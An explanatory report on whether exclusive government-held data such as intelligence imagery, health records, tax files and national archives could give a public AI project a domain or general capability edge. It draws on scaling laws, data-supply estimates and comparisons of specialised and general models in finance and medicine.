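# Could exclusive government-held data give a public AI project a capability edge?

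## What do governments hold that private AI developers do not?

A public AI project is an effort, owned or directed by one or more governments, to build advanced AI models. Private companies make most well-known models and train them largely on text and images from the public internet. Governments hold much data that never reaches the internet, such as spy-satellite images, patient records, tax files and large paper archives. A public project that trained on this data might produce models that private developers could not match.

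Public AI projects already exist in several forms. *The Global Rise of Public AI* (Sitaraman and Parek, 2025) examined the plans of nine governments and found that some buy from companies, some fund university networks, some act through partly state-owned firms, and some build and run AI themselves. In Switzerland, two public universities and the national supercomputing centre (CSCS) develop Apertus, an open language model. CSCS announced version 1.5 in July 2026 (CSCS, 2026). In the United States, the Genesis Mission, launched by presidential order in November 2025, is to train scientific models on federal data.

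Some advocates ask more of public AI than government direction. *Public AI* (Sieker, Tarkowski and colleagues, 2025) reserves the term "public AI" for systems with transparent governance and open access to their data and models, and gives Spain's Alia as a fully public example. A project that fully met this standard would share its data with everyone, including private competitors, so it could not keep an edge that came only from having the data.

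### How a model learns from data

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turns text into a prediction of what comes next. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model assigns a probability to every token that could follow a given sequence. The training program then adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually followed. Mathematically, it lowers the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. A model predicts the next word of a chemistry textbook better if it has learned some chemistry, so it can learn the subject without anyone programming it in.

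The first version of Apertus was trained on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages, according to EPFL's *Apertus*. At roughly four bytes per token of English text, that is about 60 terabytes. This figure allows a rough comparison with government archives, which are mostly measured in bytes.

Post-training follows pretraining and uses far less data. Developers show the model worked examples of good answers, or let it attempt tasks and reward the attempts that people or automatic checks score highly. The model makes some of these attempts in a training environment, a simulated workplace with tasks, tools and a scorer. A government could also contribute data for post-training, such as case files that experts have already worked through.

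In retrieval, a system searches a collection for documents relevant to a user's question and gives them to the model to use in its answer, without changing the model's weights. *How Rules for Publicly Available Data Are Shaping the Future of AI* (Castro, 2026) describes AI agents that check their facts this way against government statistics and public records. An agency with a secret archive could therefore get some of the archive's value by connecting a private company's model to it, with no new training.

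### The inventory

State-held data falls into five broad classes.

| Class | Main form | Who controls it | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence and military | Satellite and drone imagery, written reports | Intelligence agencies, armed forces | Mostly secret |
| Health | Coded records, laboratory results, clinicians' notes, scans | Public health services, veterans' departments | Approved projects only |
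| Scientific | Sensor output, simulations, experimental results | Space and weather agencies, national laboratories | Much of it open, some proprietary or secret |
| Statistical and tax | Tables and forms about people and firms | Tax authorities, statistics offices | Individual records restricted, totals public |
| Libraries and public records | Books, manuscripts, files, photographs, web pages | National libraries and archives | Mostly open to readers, much of it on paper |

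**Intelligence and military data.** The largest official figure for a holder of secret data comes from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses imagery for the US government. Its director, Whitworth (2025), said in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium* that it stores more than 290 petabytes (290,000 terabytes) in Amazon's cloud, more than all the other intelligence agencies combined. This is nearly five thousand times the size of Apertus's training text, though presumably almost all of it is images. In 2024 the agency delivered more than 325 million unclassified images, and the service it described for delivering them carries commercial satellite imagery, which private developers can also buy. The agency's written reports may matter more than its images for language models, and Whitworth said that it was starting to train leading industry models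 on those reports.

Figures for the US government as a whole are vaguer. Mark Bradley, who then oversaw the government's secrecy rules, warned in his fiscal 2018 report that agencies were creating petabytes of classified and controlled data every month, according to Nextgov's *How petabytes are crushing the security classification system* (2019). That estimate combines classified data with data that is only sensitive.

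England's National Health Service (NHS) is building a network of secure data environments, which are controlled computing facilities where approved users can analyse health records but not remove them. The network covers a population of 57 million, and in summer 2025 it had around 30 million family doctor records available, according to NHS England's *SDE operational readiness report, Q4 2025/26*. Plans to add scans, pathology and genomes were only partly complete. Researchers see de-identified records, with artificial codes in place of names and addresses (NHS England, *Secure Data Environment*). The Health Data Research Service, a single entry point for the whole country's data, opened in July 2026. It is meant to link family doctor records with hospital, prescribing and death records (NHS England, *Health Data Research Service*).

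The closest American counterpart is the Department of Veterans Affairs, which has more than 25 years of records on over 26 million patients, according to Syracuse University's *Discover High-Impact VA Data Sources*. The records include free-text progress notes, radiology reports, laboratory values, prescriptions and bills. An undated Oak Ridge National Laboratory page puts the department's central data warehouse at just over 50 terabytes, less than a five-thousandth of NGA's cloud store. But a doctor's note may be more useful for training a language model than a great many satellite images, so ranking these collections by size would be badly misleading.

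**Scientific data.** Governments widely share some of the largest archives. NASA's Earth observations, which anyone can use, total 178.7 petabytes in 18,755 collections, or 148.8 petabytes without duplicates, and grow by about 160 terabytes a day. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which its member states govern, reports an archive of more than 1,500 petabytes. That total probably includes backup copies, since the growth chart in ECMWF's *The living archive* shows the main archive alone at just under 600 petabytes in 2025. Half a million people use the centre's data, and its ERA5 dataset, which reconstructs decades of past weather, has become standard training material for AI weather models.

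National laboratories hold a more mixed collection of data. The White House order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) calls federal scientific datasets the largest such collection in the world but does not give its size. The order describes a platform that would combine open, proprietary and government-curated data, with limits for secrecy and privacy.

The US government holds tax and statistical data that cover almost everyone. The IRS processed 271.4 million returns and supplemental documents in fiscal 2025, of which almost 162.8 million were individual income tax returns. In fiscal 2024 it also received almost 4.6 billion information returns, the forms on which employers, banks and others report what they have paid to whom. The Census Bureau conducts its own surveys and censuses, and also acquires records from other agencies and private bodies, according to the Congressional Research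 Service's *Administrative Data at the U.S. Census Bureau*. Nearly all of this data consists of numbers and short entries in fixed fields, so it contains little prose for a language model to learn from.

**Libraries and public records.** The Library of Congress held 178.2 million items in fiscal 2023, including 25.77 million catalogued books, 78.5 million manuscripts and 15.7 million photographs (Library of Congress, *General Information*). Its archive of websites, including indexes, had passed 5.7 petabytes by January 2026 and contained material in 137 languages (Library of Congress, 2026).

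The National Archives (2026), which keeps the permanent records of the US government, holds 13.5 billion pieces of paper and more than 33 billion electronic records. Its record centres also store over 334,000 cubic feet of classified files. These files come to about 835 million pages at the Archives' working figure of 2,500 pages per cubic foot.

Very little of the paper records is in digital form. In April 2026, online scans covered 3.78 per cent of an estimated 12.2 billion pages of text, according to the National Archives' *Record Group Explorer* (2026). If a page averages 400 tokens, which is only a guess, all the pages together would hold nearly 5 trillion tokens, a third of what the first Apertus model was trained on. The scanned pages would hold fewer than 200 billion.

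### General and domain advantage

A capability edge can be either domain-specific or general. Suppose a public and a private laboratory train the same kind of model on the same web text with equal computing power, but the public one adds decades of tax returns. If its model then catches fraudulent returns more often but is no better at writing software or explaining physics, it has a domain advantage, limited to the field the added data came from. If the public laboratory instead adds millions of scanned books, and its model outperforms the private one in software, physics and translation as well as in history, it has a general advantage, meaning better performance across most tasks, including those unrelated to the added material.

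An advantage in one domain might serve a tax office well, but a government that hoped to overtake the leading private laboratories would need a general one.

### Four tests for a dataset

A dataset has to pass four tests to provide any kind of advantage.

1. **Exclusivity.** Competitors lack the data and have no good substitute for it. ERA5 fails, valuable as it is, because private developers can train on it too. Tax data does better. An employer keeps copies of the forms it files, but no company has all 4.6 billion.
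2. **Novelty.** The data teaches a model something that it could not learn from the web or from synthetic data, which a model or a simulation produces. Size is a poor guide. The hundred-millionth tax return has much the same boxes as the first. The Special Competitive Studies Project, a US policy group, argues that models for science can often manage with far less data than language models need, provided that it is relevant and of high quality.
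3. **Permission.** The law lets a model train on the data. Permission to study records does not automatically cover this. The NHS, for example, approves each project separately and supplies only the patient information that the project needs.
4. **Readiness.** The data is digital, well documented and connected well enough to use. Most of the National Archives' paper fails at the first hurdle. Health records can fail later on: the veterans' department loses sight of patients when they visit private doctors, as UCSF Pepper Center's *Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) Data* points out, so a file may show half of an illness.

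Data that only a government can access tends to be less ready to use. ECMWF labels every weather field with its time, altitude and the model version that produced it, and a request written decades ago still retrieves the same data. An archive has a strong reason to keep its data this orderly when it serves a large outside public, and less reason when it is closed. But at least part of NGA's secret imagery is probably ready to use, because the agency runs image-recognition models over its pictures for some 20,000 military users, and people train the models and check their results.

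### Who expects an edge

The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan called AI-ready scientific data a "national strategic asset", as Hendrix (2025) noted in *Trump Executive Order Launches AI Genesis Mission*, and the Genesis order promises faster discovery in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and critical materials. BioCentury's *HDRS launches as a single front door to U.K. health data* (2026) describes Britain as betting that its health records offer a resource on a scale no other country can match. Both hopes concern particular fields, so any advantage would be confined to them. The Special Competitive Studies Project also counts data among America's strengths, but seriously questions whether the data is ready to use. It finds that researchers keep much of their data to themselves, often in incompatible formats, and that the country lacks the tools and common standards to share it.

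Others expect less. Imanol Schlag, one of the leaders of Apertus, says the project does not aim to compete with private companies' frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. Castro, who wants permissive rules for web data, attributes broad ability to the variety of the open internet, including its slang, dialects and obscure technical topics. Castro thinks a model trained only on licensed collections, such as news archives and academic journals, would be brittle, good on specialised material and poor on everything else. A model trained only on government files would have the same weakness. But a public project would probably start with the web text that everyone uses and add its own archives, which might then make little difference outside the subjects they cover.

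## How does more data make a model more capable, and is the frontier short of it?

Adding an archive to the text everyone already uses makes the training set larger. Researchers have found that as the training set grows, a language model's average error falls along a smooth, flattening curve called a scaling law. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022), a DeepMind paper, presents the best-known version, fitted to the results of more than 400 training runs.

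### The scaling law, term by term

The law adds up three quantities:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, the average of −log p (natural log) that pretraining lowers. N is the number of weights in the model, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. The other letters are constants that the researchers chose to fit the curve to their results.

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can know for certain which word follows "She opened the door and saw". Hoffmann and colleagues estimated it at 1.69. A/N^α is the extra loss from having a limited number of weights. With their values of A = 406.4 and α = 0.34, it is 0.034 for a model with a trillion weights. B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text, with each piece seen once. They found B = 410.7 and β = 0.28 for this term, which is the only one an archive can shrink.

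Meta used 30 trillion tokens to train its Llama 4 Behemoth model, according to *Unlocking a Million Times More Data for AI* (2025), an essay from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. With a training set of that size, the data term is about 0.0692, and another trillion tokens lowers it to 0.0685. For a model with a trillion weights, the extra tokens reduce the total loss from 1.7930 to 1.7923 and raise the typical probability it gives to the correct next token (the geometric mean) from 16.65 to 16.66 per cent.

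More of the same text therefore adds little. Each doubling of the text cuts the data term by about 18 per cent, so halving the term takes about twelve times as much text. If the US government scanned all of the National Archives' paper, perhaps 5 trillion tokens, and added it to those 30 trillion, the data term would fall by about 0.003.

The constants themselves are disputed. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from the colours of a published chart and fitted the curve again. They got a higher floor (E = 1.8172) and quite different data constants (B = 2085.43, β = 0.3658). One of the original team's lead researchers confirmed the cause, which was that their fitting program had stopped too early. The re-estimate leaves even less for extra text to do:

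| Training text | Data term, Hoffmann and colleagues | Data term, Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 30 trillion tokens | 0.0692 | 0.0245 |
| 31 trillion | 0.0685 | 0.0242 |
| 60 trillion | 0.0570 | 0.0190 |
| 300 trillion | 0.0363 | 0.0106 |
| 30 trillion × 1 million | 0.0014 | 0.0002 |

The lower rows are rough estimates at best. The runs behind the formula used at most 500 billion tokens, a sixtieth of the amount in the first row. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula's predictions get worse the further one moves from those runs.

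Small changes in loss can still matter. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion weights and was trained on about 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues built its successor, Chinchilla, to test their law, with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion training tokens. By the formula, the two models' losses differ by less than 0.06. Yet Chinchilla did better on 51 of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and scored 46 per cent in college physics against Gopher's 34. The National Archives' paper would reduce loss by about a twentieth as much as the step from Gopher to Chinchilla, and the extra trillion tokens by about a hundredth as much.

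### What average loss leaves out

All of this concerns average loss on text much like the training text, which for a language model mostly means the web. That average barely changes when a model learns a rare skill. Suppose that one token in a million belongs to a subject the web barely covers, such as how a tax inspector works through a suspicious return, and that new training data cuts the loss on those tokens from 5 to 1, taking the model from nearly guessing to competent on that subject. The average loss would fall by 0.000004, less than a hundredth of the gain from the extra trillion tokens of web text.

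*Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, distinguishes three kinds of data shortage. A developer can be short of quantity (more data like the data it has), quality (better demonstrations of skills already in the data) or coverage (knowledge and skills that the data lacks altogether). The scaling law measures the value of quantity but provides very little information about coverage, which is where a government's closed files are most likely to differ from the web.

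### Is the frontier running out of text?

Worries about the quantity of data peaked a few years ago. In 2022, researchers at Epoch AI, a group that tracks trends in AI, predicted that developers would run out of high-quality text by 2024. Their latest revision, *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), puts the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 per cent range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected developers to exhaust it between 2026 and 2032.

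Two findings account for most of the change. The first estimate had given heavy weight to curated collections such as books and scientific papers, but later work showed that carefully filtered web pages, which are far more plentiful, could do better. That raised the estimate about fivefold. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff et al., 2023) then showed that a model can train on the same text several times without much harm to the result, which Villalobos and colleagues counted as a further two- to fivefold increase.

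Both findings weaken the case for state archives as a source of bulk text. A page of carefully curated official prose does not necessarily improve a model more than a well-chosen web page. And a private laboratory without the public project's extra trillions of tokens can make up part of the difference by training repeatedly on the text it already has.

Developers also often train on far more text than the scaling law recommends, which is about 20 tokens per weight for a fixed training budget. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, explains that they do this to get a small model that is cheap to run. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that the public stock of text would last until 2027 if developers exceeded the recommended ratio by a factor of five, and until 2025 if they exceeded it by a factor of a hundred. Behemoth's training set, at 30 trillion tokens, was a tenth of their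 central estimate of that stock.

By September 2026, Forethought judged that limits on the quantity and quality of text were already somewhat reducing the gains from larger pretraining runs. The frontier therefore seems to be short of good new text, but progress has not slowed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises an assessment of Anthropic by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025, and saw no bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further. If a shortage of web text were holding the leading laboratories back badly, a slowdown should have shown up by now.

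### Data that models make for themselves

The laboratories kept up the pace of progress largely by changing what they train on. According to 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, many people thought in 2024 that progress from ever-larger language models was fading. At the time, developers were just starting to teach models to reason through reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward).

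The leading companies publish little about how they do this, but the outline is well known. *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article from the AI news site Transformer, describes roughly how it works for mathematics. A model produces a large supply of problems and answers, a checking step throws out the wrong answers, and the developer trains the next model on the rest. This works because checking an answer is usually easier than finding it. Reinforcement learning in training environments also depends on checking, since the scorer must recognise which attempts succeeded. DeepMind's game-playing system AlphaZero, for example, mastered chess in four hours by playing against itself and learning from its wins and losses.

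Transformer reports that AI companies now spend billions of dollars a year on data from outside suppliers, and that by some guesses about a fifth of their computing goes into generating data. Some of the money buys expertise. OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models step by step, so that its own models can learn the process as well as the finished spreadsheet. Buying data like this widens the range of work that the training data covers. A government whose staff have rare skills would struggle to stop private laboratories from hiring its former employees.

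Several measures show the effect on capability. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared progress before and after the arrival of reasoning models and found the trend two to three times as steep afterwards on three of four measures. One of the three was METR's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a skilled human if a model can complete it in half of its attempts. The horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025 in the original data, according to METR (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) have since added much longer tasks to METR's test, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They found in November that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The exact horizons are less certain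 than the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for more uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

The gains are uneven. Progress accelerated on three of Epoch AI's four measures, which rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. The fourth, in which models get only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, though it covers a short period. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

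This unevenness follows from how synthetic data works. A good checker adds information to synthetic data. The rules of chess determined which games AlphaZero had won, and a proof checker can establish which of a model's proofs are sound, including proofs that no human has written. IFP dismisses synthetic data as merely a compressed form of the data it came from, which is too strong where a good checker exists but much closer to the truth where none does. A model that was not trained on how a tax inspector works cannot write reliable examples of that work, and another model with the same gap cannot reliably mark them. Sceptics quoted by Transformer describe this as a catch-22 for messy real-world work in general.

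Even where synthetic data helps, it seems to need some human data alongside it. Forethought notes that purely synthetic training sets often do worse than mixtures that include some human writing. Good environments are also hard to build quickly. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds them for several leading AI developers, told Transformer that there are only so many top specialists to hire and that rushing the work produces "slop".

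### A million times more data?

Some advocates of opening up closed data base their case on how much of it exists. IFP compares the few hundred terabytes in a leading model's training set with the 180 to 200 zettabytes that the world has digitised, and concludes that there is more than a million times as much data as models use. A zettabyte is a billion terabytes, so on these figures the ratio is nearer a billion. IFP calls this a problem of access and proposes attribution-based control, which would let owners decide which of a model's predictions their data supports.

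*A Comprehensive Analysis of US Science Datasets* (Thompson, 2026) makes a similar argument about the federal archives that the Genesis Mission might use. Thompson, who runs the website LifeArchitect.ai, lists 30 datasets totaling about 3,600 petabytes. At four bytes per token, that is 0.9 quintillion tokens, which Thompson describes as 14,000 times the estimated training data of OpenAI's GPT-5.

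That figure depends mostly on the rate used to convert bytes to tokens. Thompson concedes that scientific data "does not tokenize like English text" but applies the rate for English prose anyway to keep the numbers simple. Nearly a fifth of the total, 700 petabytes, consists of logs of how supercomputers at Oak Ridge read and wrote files. Another 500 petabytes is for an X-ray facility, but the supporting quotation describes data that the facility "will generate". The Materials Project, a database of more than 150,000 inorganic compounds that researchers search for new battery and superconductor materials, accounts for about 1/7,000 of the total.

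Thermometer data shows why the conversion fails. A thermometer that records the temperature every second as an eight-byte number produces about 690,000 bytes a day. At four bytes per token, that is about 170,000 tokens, longer than most novels. But each reading is almost the same as the one before. A model soon gives the next reading a probability close to 1, so its −log p drops to nearly zero and the training program has almost nothing left to adjust. Part of what remains is random jitter in the instrument, which belongs to the floor, E, because no amount of training can predict it. The useful patterns in the data, such as the daily cycle or the arrival of a cold front, might take only a paragraph to describe.

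Images raise the same difficulty. Villalobos and colleagues assumed that an image is worth about 30 tokens of text. At Thompson's rate, a three-megabyte photograph would count as 750,000 tokens, or 25,000 times as many. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency keeps 290 petabytes in the cloud, which would be more than 70 quadrillion tokens at Thompson's rate but fewer than 3 trillion if each three megabytes counted as 30 tokens. Neither number is very reliable. Satellite scenes are usually larger than photographs, and a model may need many more than 30 tokens to make good use of one. But an estimate that can change by a factor of 25,000 with one assumption cannot show that an archive is far larger than GPT-5's training data in any useful sense.

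Another weakness of global totals is that they can include copies. *Will we run out of data?* (2022), the technical paper behind Epoch AI's estimates, cites an earlier figure of 33 zettabytes for the data "created, captured, or replicated" worldwide in a year. A film that millions of people download would count millions of times, but a model would learn very little from the second copy.

Computing power also limits how much of an archive anyone can use. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, so for a model of a given size, the computing needed grows in proportion to the number of tokens. One pass through Thompson's 0.9 quintillion tokens would take about 30,000 times as much computing as one pass through 30 trillion. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projected that the largest models of 2030 would use 1,000 times as much computing as the largest models when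 it was published. A public project would have to filter, sample or summarise the archive before training on it, and the amount it used would depend more on its computing budget than on the archive's size.

Suppose all these objections failed, and a government had a million times more text, as good as the web's, and the computers to train on it. The last row of the table shows that the data term would fall by 0.068 with the 2022 constants, only a little more than the gap between Gopher and Chinchilla, and by less than half as much with the re-estimated constants. That would be a real improvement, but a small one for a millionfold increase in data.

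IFP's argument does hold for coverage, because most records of how people do skilled work never reach the web. Organisations rely on these records, so they have good reason to keep them accurate. A small, well-chosen set of them can teach a model something that trillions of web tokens leave out. IFP's own history of AI includes the example of ImageNet, a single collection of labelled pictures that led to a sharp improvement in image recognition.

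Government-held records could be especially useful when they pair a decision with what happened next. A tax file may contain both the return and the result of the audit, and a patient's record may contain both a first diagnosis and the biopsy that proved it wrong. Such outcomes could be used to score a model's answers, which reinforcement learning requires and lacks a way to do outside mathematics and programming. A model could also learn from them where the experts' original decisions were wrong, whereas recordings of experts at work mostly teach a model to match them.

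Private laboratories can collect some of this data themselves. Forethought estimates that if 1,000 people in a job recorded their work for four months, AI could learn from about 300 years of experience in that job. But recordings of doctors made this year cannot show how their patients will be doing in 20 years. To learn about long-term outcomes now, a developer needs records that already span decades, such as those held by the US Department of Veterans Affairs.

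## Does specialised data improve a model in general, or only in its field?

A model trained on government files that record both decisions and their outcomes would probably get better at the kind of work those files cover. To find out whether it also got better at anything else, a developer could train two copies of one model, one with the files and one without, and test both on unrelated tasks. Few developers have published a comparison like this. Most of the evidence comes from companies and hospitals that added data from their own field and then tested mainly in that field.

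### A language model for finance

BloombergGPT is the best-known attempt to use a company's archive to build a better language model. Bloomberg sells financial data and news, and its analysts have collected financial documents for forty years. The company combined 363 billion tokens of financial text with 345 billion tokens of general text, such as Wikipedia and ordinary web pages, and trained a model with 50 billion weights from scratch on 569 billion tokens of the mixture (Wu, İrsoy and colleagues, 2023, *BloombergGPT*).

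Financial text made up 51 per cent of the training data, but rivals could have obtained most of it. Pages from finance-related websites accounted for 42 per cent of all tokens. Outside news sources supplied another 5 per cent and company filings, which are public, 2 per cent. Bloomberg's own journalism and analysis came to 0.7 per cent. The experiment therefore tested well-chosen specialised text much more than exclusive data.

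On financial tasks, Bloomberg's model outscored the general models that Bloomberg could run. It averaged 62.5 out of 100 on five public tasks, against 54.4 for BLOOM, which has about three and a half times as many weights. The lead was larger on Bloomberg's own tests of financial sentiment, where it averaged 62.5 against 35.8 for the best rival. A headline about 10,000 job cuts is bad news in ordinary English but can raise a share price, and a model trained on a lot of market commentary is more likely to classify it correctly. The model's training data also probably included some of the test documents, without their labels.

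Wu and colleagues report that BloombergGPT matches or beats similar models on tests outside finance. But it used about 45 per cent more computing than OPT, the model closest to it in size, and three times as much as GPT-NeoX. A small lead over them on general tests is therefore not evidence that financial text helps in other fields.

The lead in finance did not last long. Li, Chan and colleagues (2023) ran OpenAI's general model GPT-4 on the same public tasks in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* They also listed the best small models other researchers had built for each task.

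| Task (scores out of 100) | BloombergGPT | GPT-4 | Small model built for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of sentences from financial news | 51 | 86 | 84 |
| Sentiment towards a particular company or topic | 75.1 | 88.1 | 87.1 |
| Sorting headlines about gold | 82.2 | 86.0 | 95.4 |
| Questions about earnings reports | 43.4 | 76.5 | 61.2 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 60.8 | 56.7 | 82.7 |

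GPT-4 won four of the five. Li and colleagues suggest that its larger size may explain this. So the financial text may still have helped BloombergGPT, but less than whatever OpenAI did to make a better general model.

The last column shows how narrow the benefit of specialised data can be. A conditional random field, a simple statistical method that predates large language models, scored 82.7 at finding names after training on documents that closely resembled the test documents. The same method scored 17.2 on the same task after training on general text.

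### Medical models against the models they came from

Developers of medical models usually start with a finished general model and train it further to predict the next token in medical text, which is called continued pretraining. Many also add post-training on medical questions. Since the general model still exists, anyone can compare it with the medical version.

Early comparisons favoured general models over specialised ones. In 2023 Google's Med-PaLM 2, a model tuned for medicine, was among the strongest on medical exam questions. Microsoft researchers then tested GPT-4, changing only the way they prompted it and not its weights. Their method, Medprompt, gave the model similar questions with their solutions, had it write out its reasoning, and combined its answers across several orderings of the options. According to *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI*, this method could match or exceed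 specialised medical training on standard tests.

*Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024) compared seven medical language models with the general models they were built from. With three worked examples in the prompt, the medical version did better in 12.1 per cent of comparisons, tied in 49.8 per cent and did worse in 38.2 per cent. The researchers tuned the prompt separately for each model, so that neither was tested with a prompt that suited only the other. An extended version, *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024), covered ten medical models and added questions about clinical notes. On the clinical-note questions, the medical versions did better in 26.7 per cent of comparisons and worse in 56.7 per cent.

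Those models had continued their training on publicly available biomedical text, much of which was probably already in their base models' training data. Their failure is good evidence that repeating public papers in training adds little, but much weaker evidence about closed records that no general model has been trained on.

Newer medical models do beat the models they were built on. In *Medmarks*, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) tested 61 models on 30 medical benchmarks and ranked them by win rate, which measures how often each model beats the others. On tasks with checkable answers, Google's MedGemma 27B scored 0.502 against 0.461 for its base, Gemma 3, and a Chinese model called AntAngelMed scored 0.552 against 0.517 for its base. General models from the leading laboratories still came first, with Gemini 3 Pro Preview scoring 0.663 on these tasks and GPT-5.2 scoring 0.639 on open-ended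 ones.

The benefit also seems to shrink as the base model improves. In *Evaluating Multi-Turn Multimodal Diagnostic Reasoning on Challenging Real-World Clinical Cases* (2026), medical training helped the 4-billion-weight version of Gemma 3 in most specialties. The 27-billion-weight version gained in some specialties but not in nephrology, neurology or radiology. Perhaps the larger model had already learned much of what the medical training offered. If so, a frontier model would gain even less from such data.

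Comparisons between finished products are harder to interpret. In *AI-enabled clinical decision support in breast cancer care*, specialists rated ChatGPT-5 Thinking above two medical products, OpenEvidence and Prof. Valmed, without knowing which system had produced each answer. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* found that most medical models did no better than several general ones. It warns against concluding that medical training is useless, because the systems also differed in age, size and overall ability.

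### New facts, new skills and new kinds of input

Specialised data can give a model facts, such as a drug's side effects; skills, such as taking a patient's history; and the ability to read a new kind of input, such as a photograph of a retina. The medical results contradict each other less when these three are considered separately.

The largest gains have come from new kinds of input. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* (Sellergren, Kazemzadeh et al., 2026) describes how Google built MedGemma by training Gemma 3 on millions of medical images paired with text. The scores below compare the versions with 27 billion weights with Gemini 2.5 Pro, then one of Google's best general models.

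| Test (per cent correct) | Gemma 3 | MedGemma | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retina photographs | 20.3 | 75.3 | 27.7 |
| Tissue samples under a microscope | 42.2 | 71.6 | 42.7 |
| Skin photographs | 66.9 | 71.7 | 81.0 |
| MedQA, medical exam questions | 74.9 | 86.2 | 93.9 |
| MedXpertQA, harder questions in text | 15.7 | 25.7 | 43.1 |

MedGemma more than tripled its base model's score on retina scans and beat the much larger Gemini by a wide margin. On medical exam questions it improved by about 11 points but still scored below Gemini, even though it used extra computing when answering. The web has plenty of medical prose but far fewer labelled retina scans, which probably explains most of the difference. The team added no medical text during continued pretraining because it considered Gemma's original mixture already broad and large, and it used medical questions only in post-training.

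Some of the retina gain may be because the test photographs came from the same collection as some of the training photographs. But on chest X-rays from a source that the team had kept out of development, MedGemma scored 49.9, compared with 26.2 for its base model and 37.0 for Gemini. The measure penalises both missed findings and false alarms.

Google also ran both versions on general tests of knowledge and reasoning, which makes this close to the two-copy experiment described at the start. Sellergren and colleagues report that the medical training made the model much better at medical tasks and slightly worse on the general tests.

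For skills, the nearest existing parallel to a public project with closed records is a language model called Lang1. Jiang, Chen and colleagues trained it on 80 billion tokens from the patient records of NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital system, and 627 billion tokens from the web (*Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations*, 2025). They tested it on five predictions that hospitals need, including whether a patient will return within 30 days and whether an insurer will refuse to pay. They scored it by AUROC, which for the first of these is the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a random patient who returned than to one who did not, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

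Without training on the particular task, both general and specialised models did poorly on four of the five predictions, scoring between 36.6 and 71.7 per cent. Jiang and colleagues then fine-tuned the models by training them further on labelled examples of each task. A Lang1 model with one billion weights then beat fine-tuned general models up to 70 times its size by 3.64 to 6.75 per cent. The advantage carried over to other clinical tasks and to another health system. Closed records therefore gave an edge within medicine at low cost, but the hospital needed labelled outcomes as well as a large store of notes.

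KMed-31B, which the Korean internet company NAVER built from Google's Gemma 4, improved at handling difficult health conversations without any closed records. According to *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), training raised its score on HealthBench Hard, a set of such conversations that a grader marks against a list of criteria, from 23.8 to 51.5 when the model reasoned before answering. This was the highest score in the comparison, which included proprietary models, though the scores were not adjusted for longer answers. Its results on four multiple-choice exams stayed level or rose slightly. Apparently, the model already had most of the medical knowledge, and training taught it to ask for missing information and recognise when a request was based on a mistake.

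NAVER got this result from about 38,000 public exam questions and published cases, and tens of thousands of simulated consultations. Gemma 4 wrote both sides of each consultation, and another general model, Kimi-K3, wrote the sample answers and most of the marking criteria. Any competent laboratory could do the same. A health service that hopes to gain an edge from its own consultations would have to show that a model learns something from them that it would not learn from these simulations.

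Even within a field, the gains can be uneven. In *PsychiatryBench*, MedGemma beat nearly all the general models at classifying specific disorders, but scored 81.7 per cent on drawing up management plans, compared with 96.2 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?* (2025) found that specialist medical imaging models adapted poorly to rare types of scan, and recommended general models as a workable alternative for those scans.

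### Training or retrieval for facts

Facts are the easiest of the three to supply without training. Each time a sentence appears in training, the program shifts the weights only a little, so a detail that occurs once in a large archive may have almost no lasting effect. Retrieval adds the document itself to the model's input. The agency can correct the document overnight, see which file an answer came from, and withhold the file from users without clearance, none of which is easy once a fact is in the weights.

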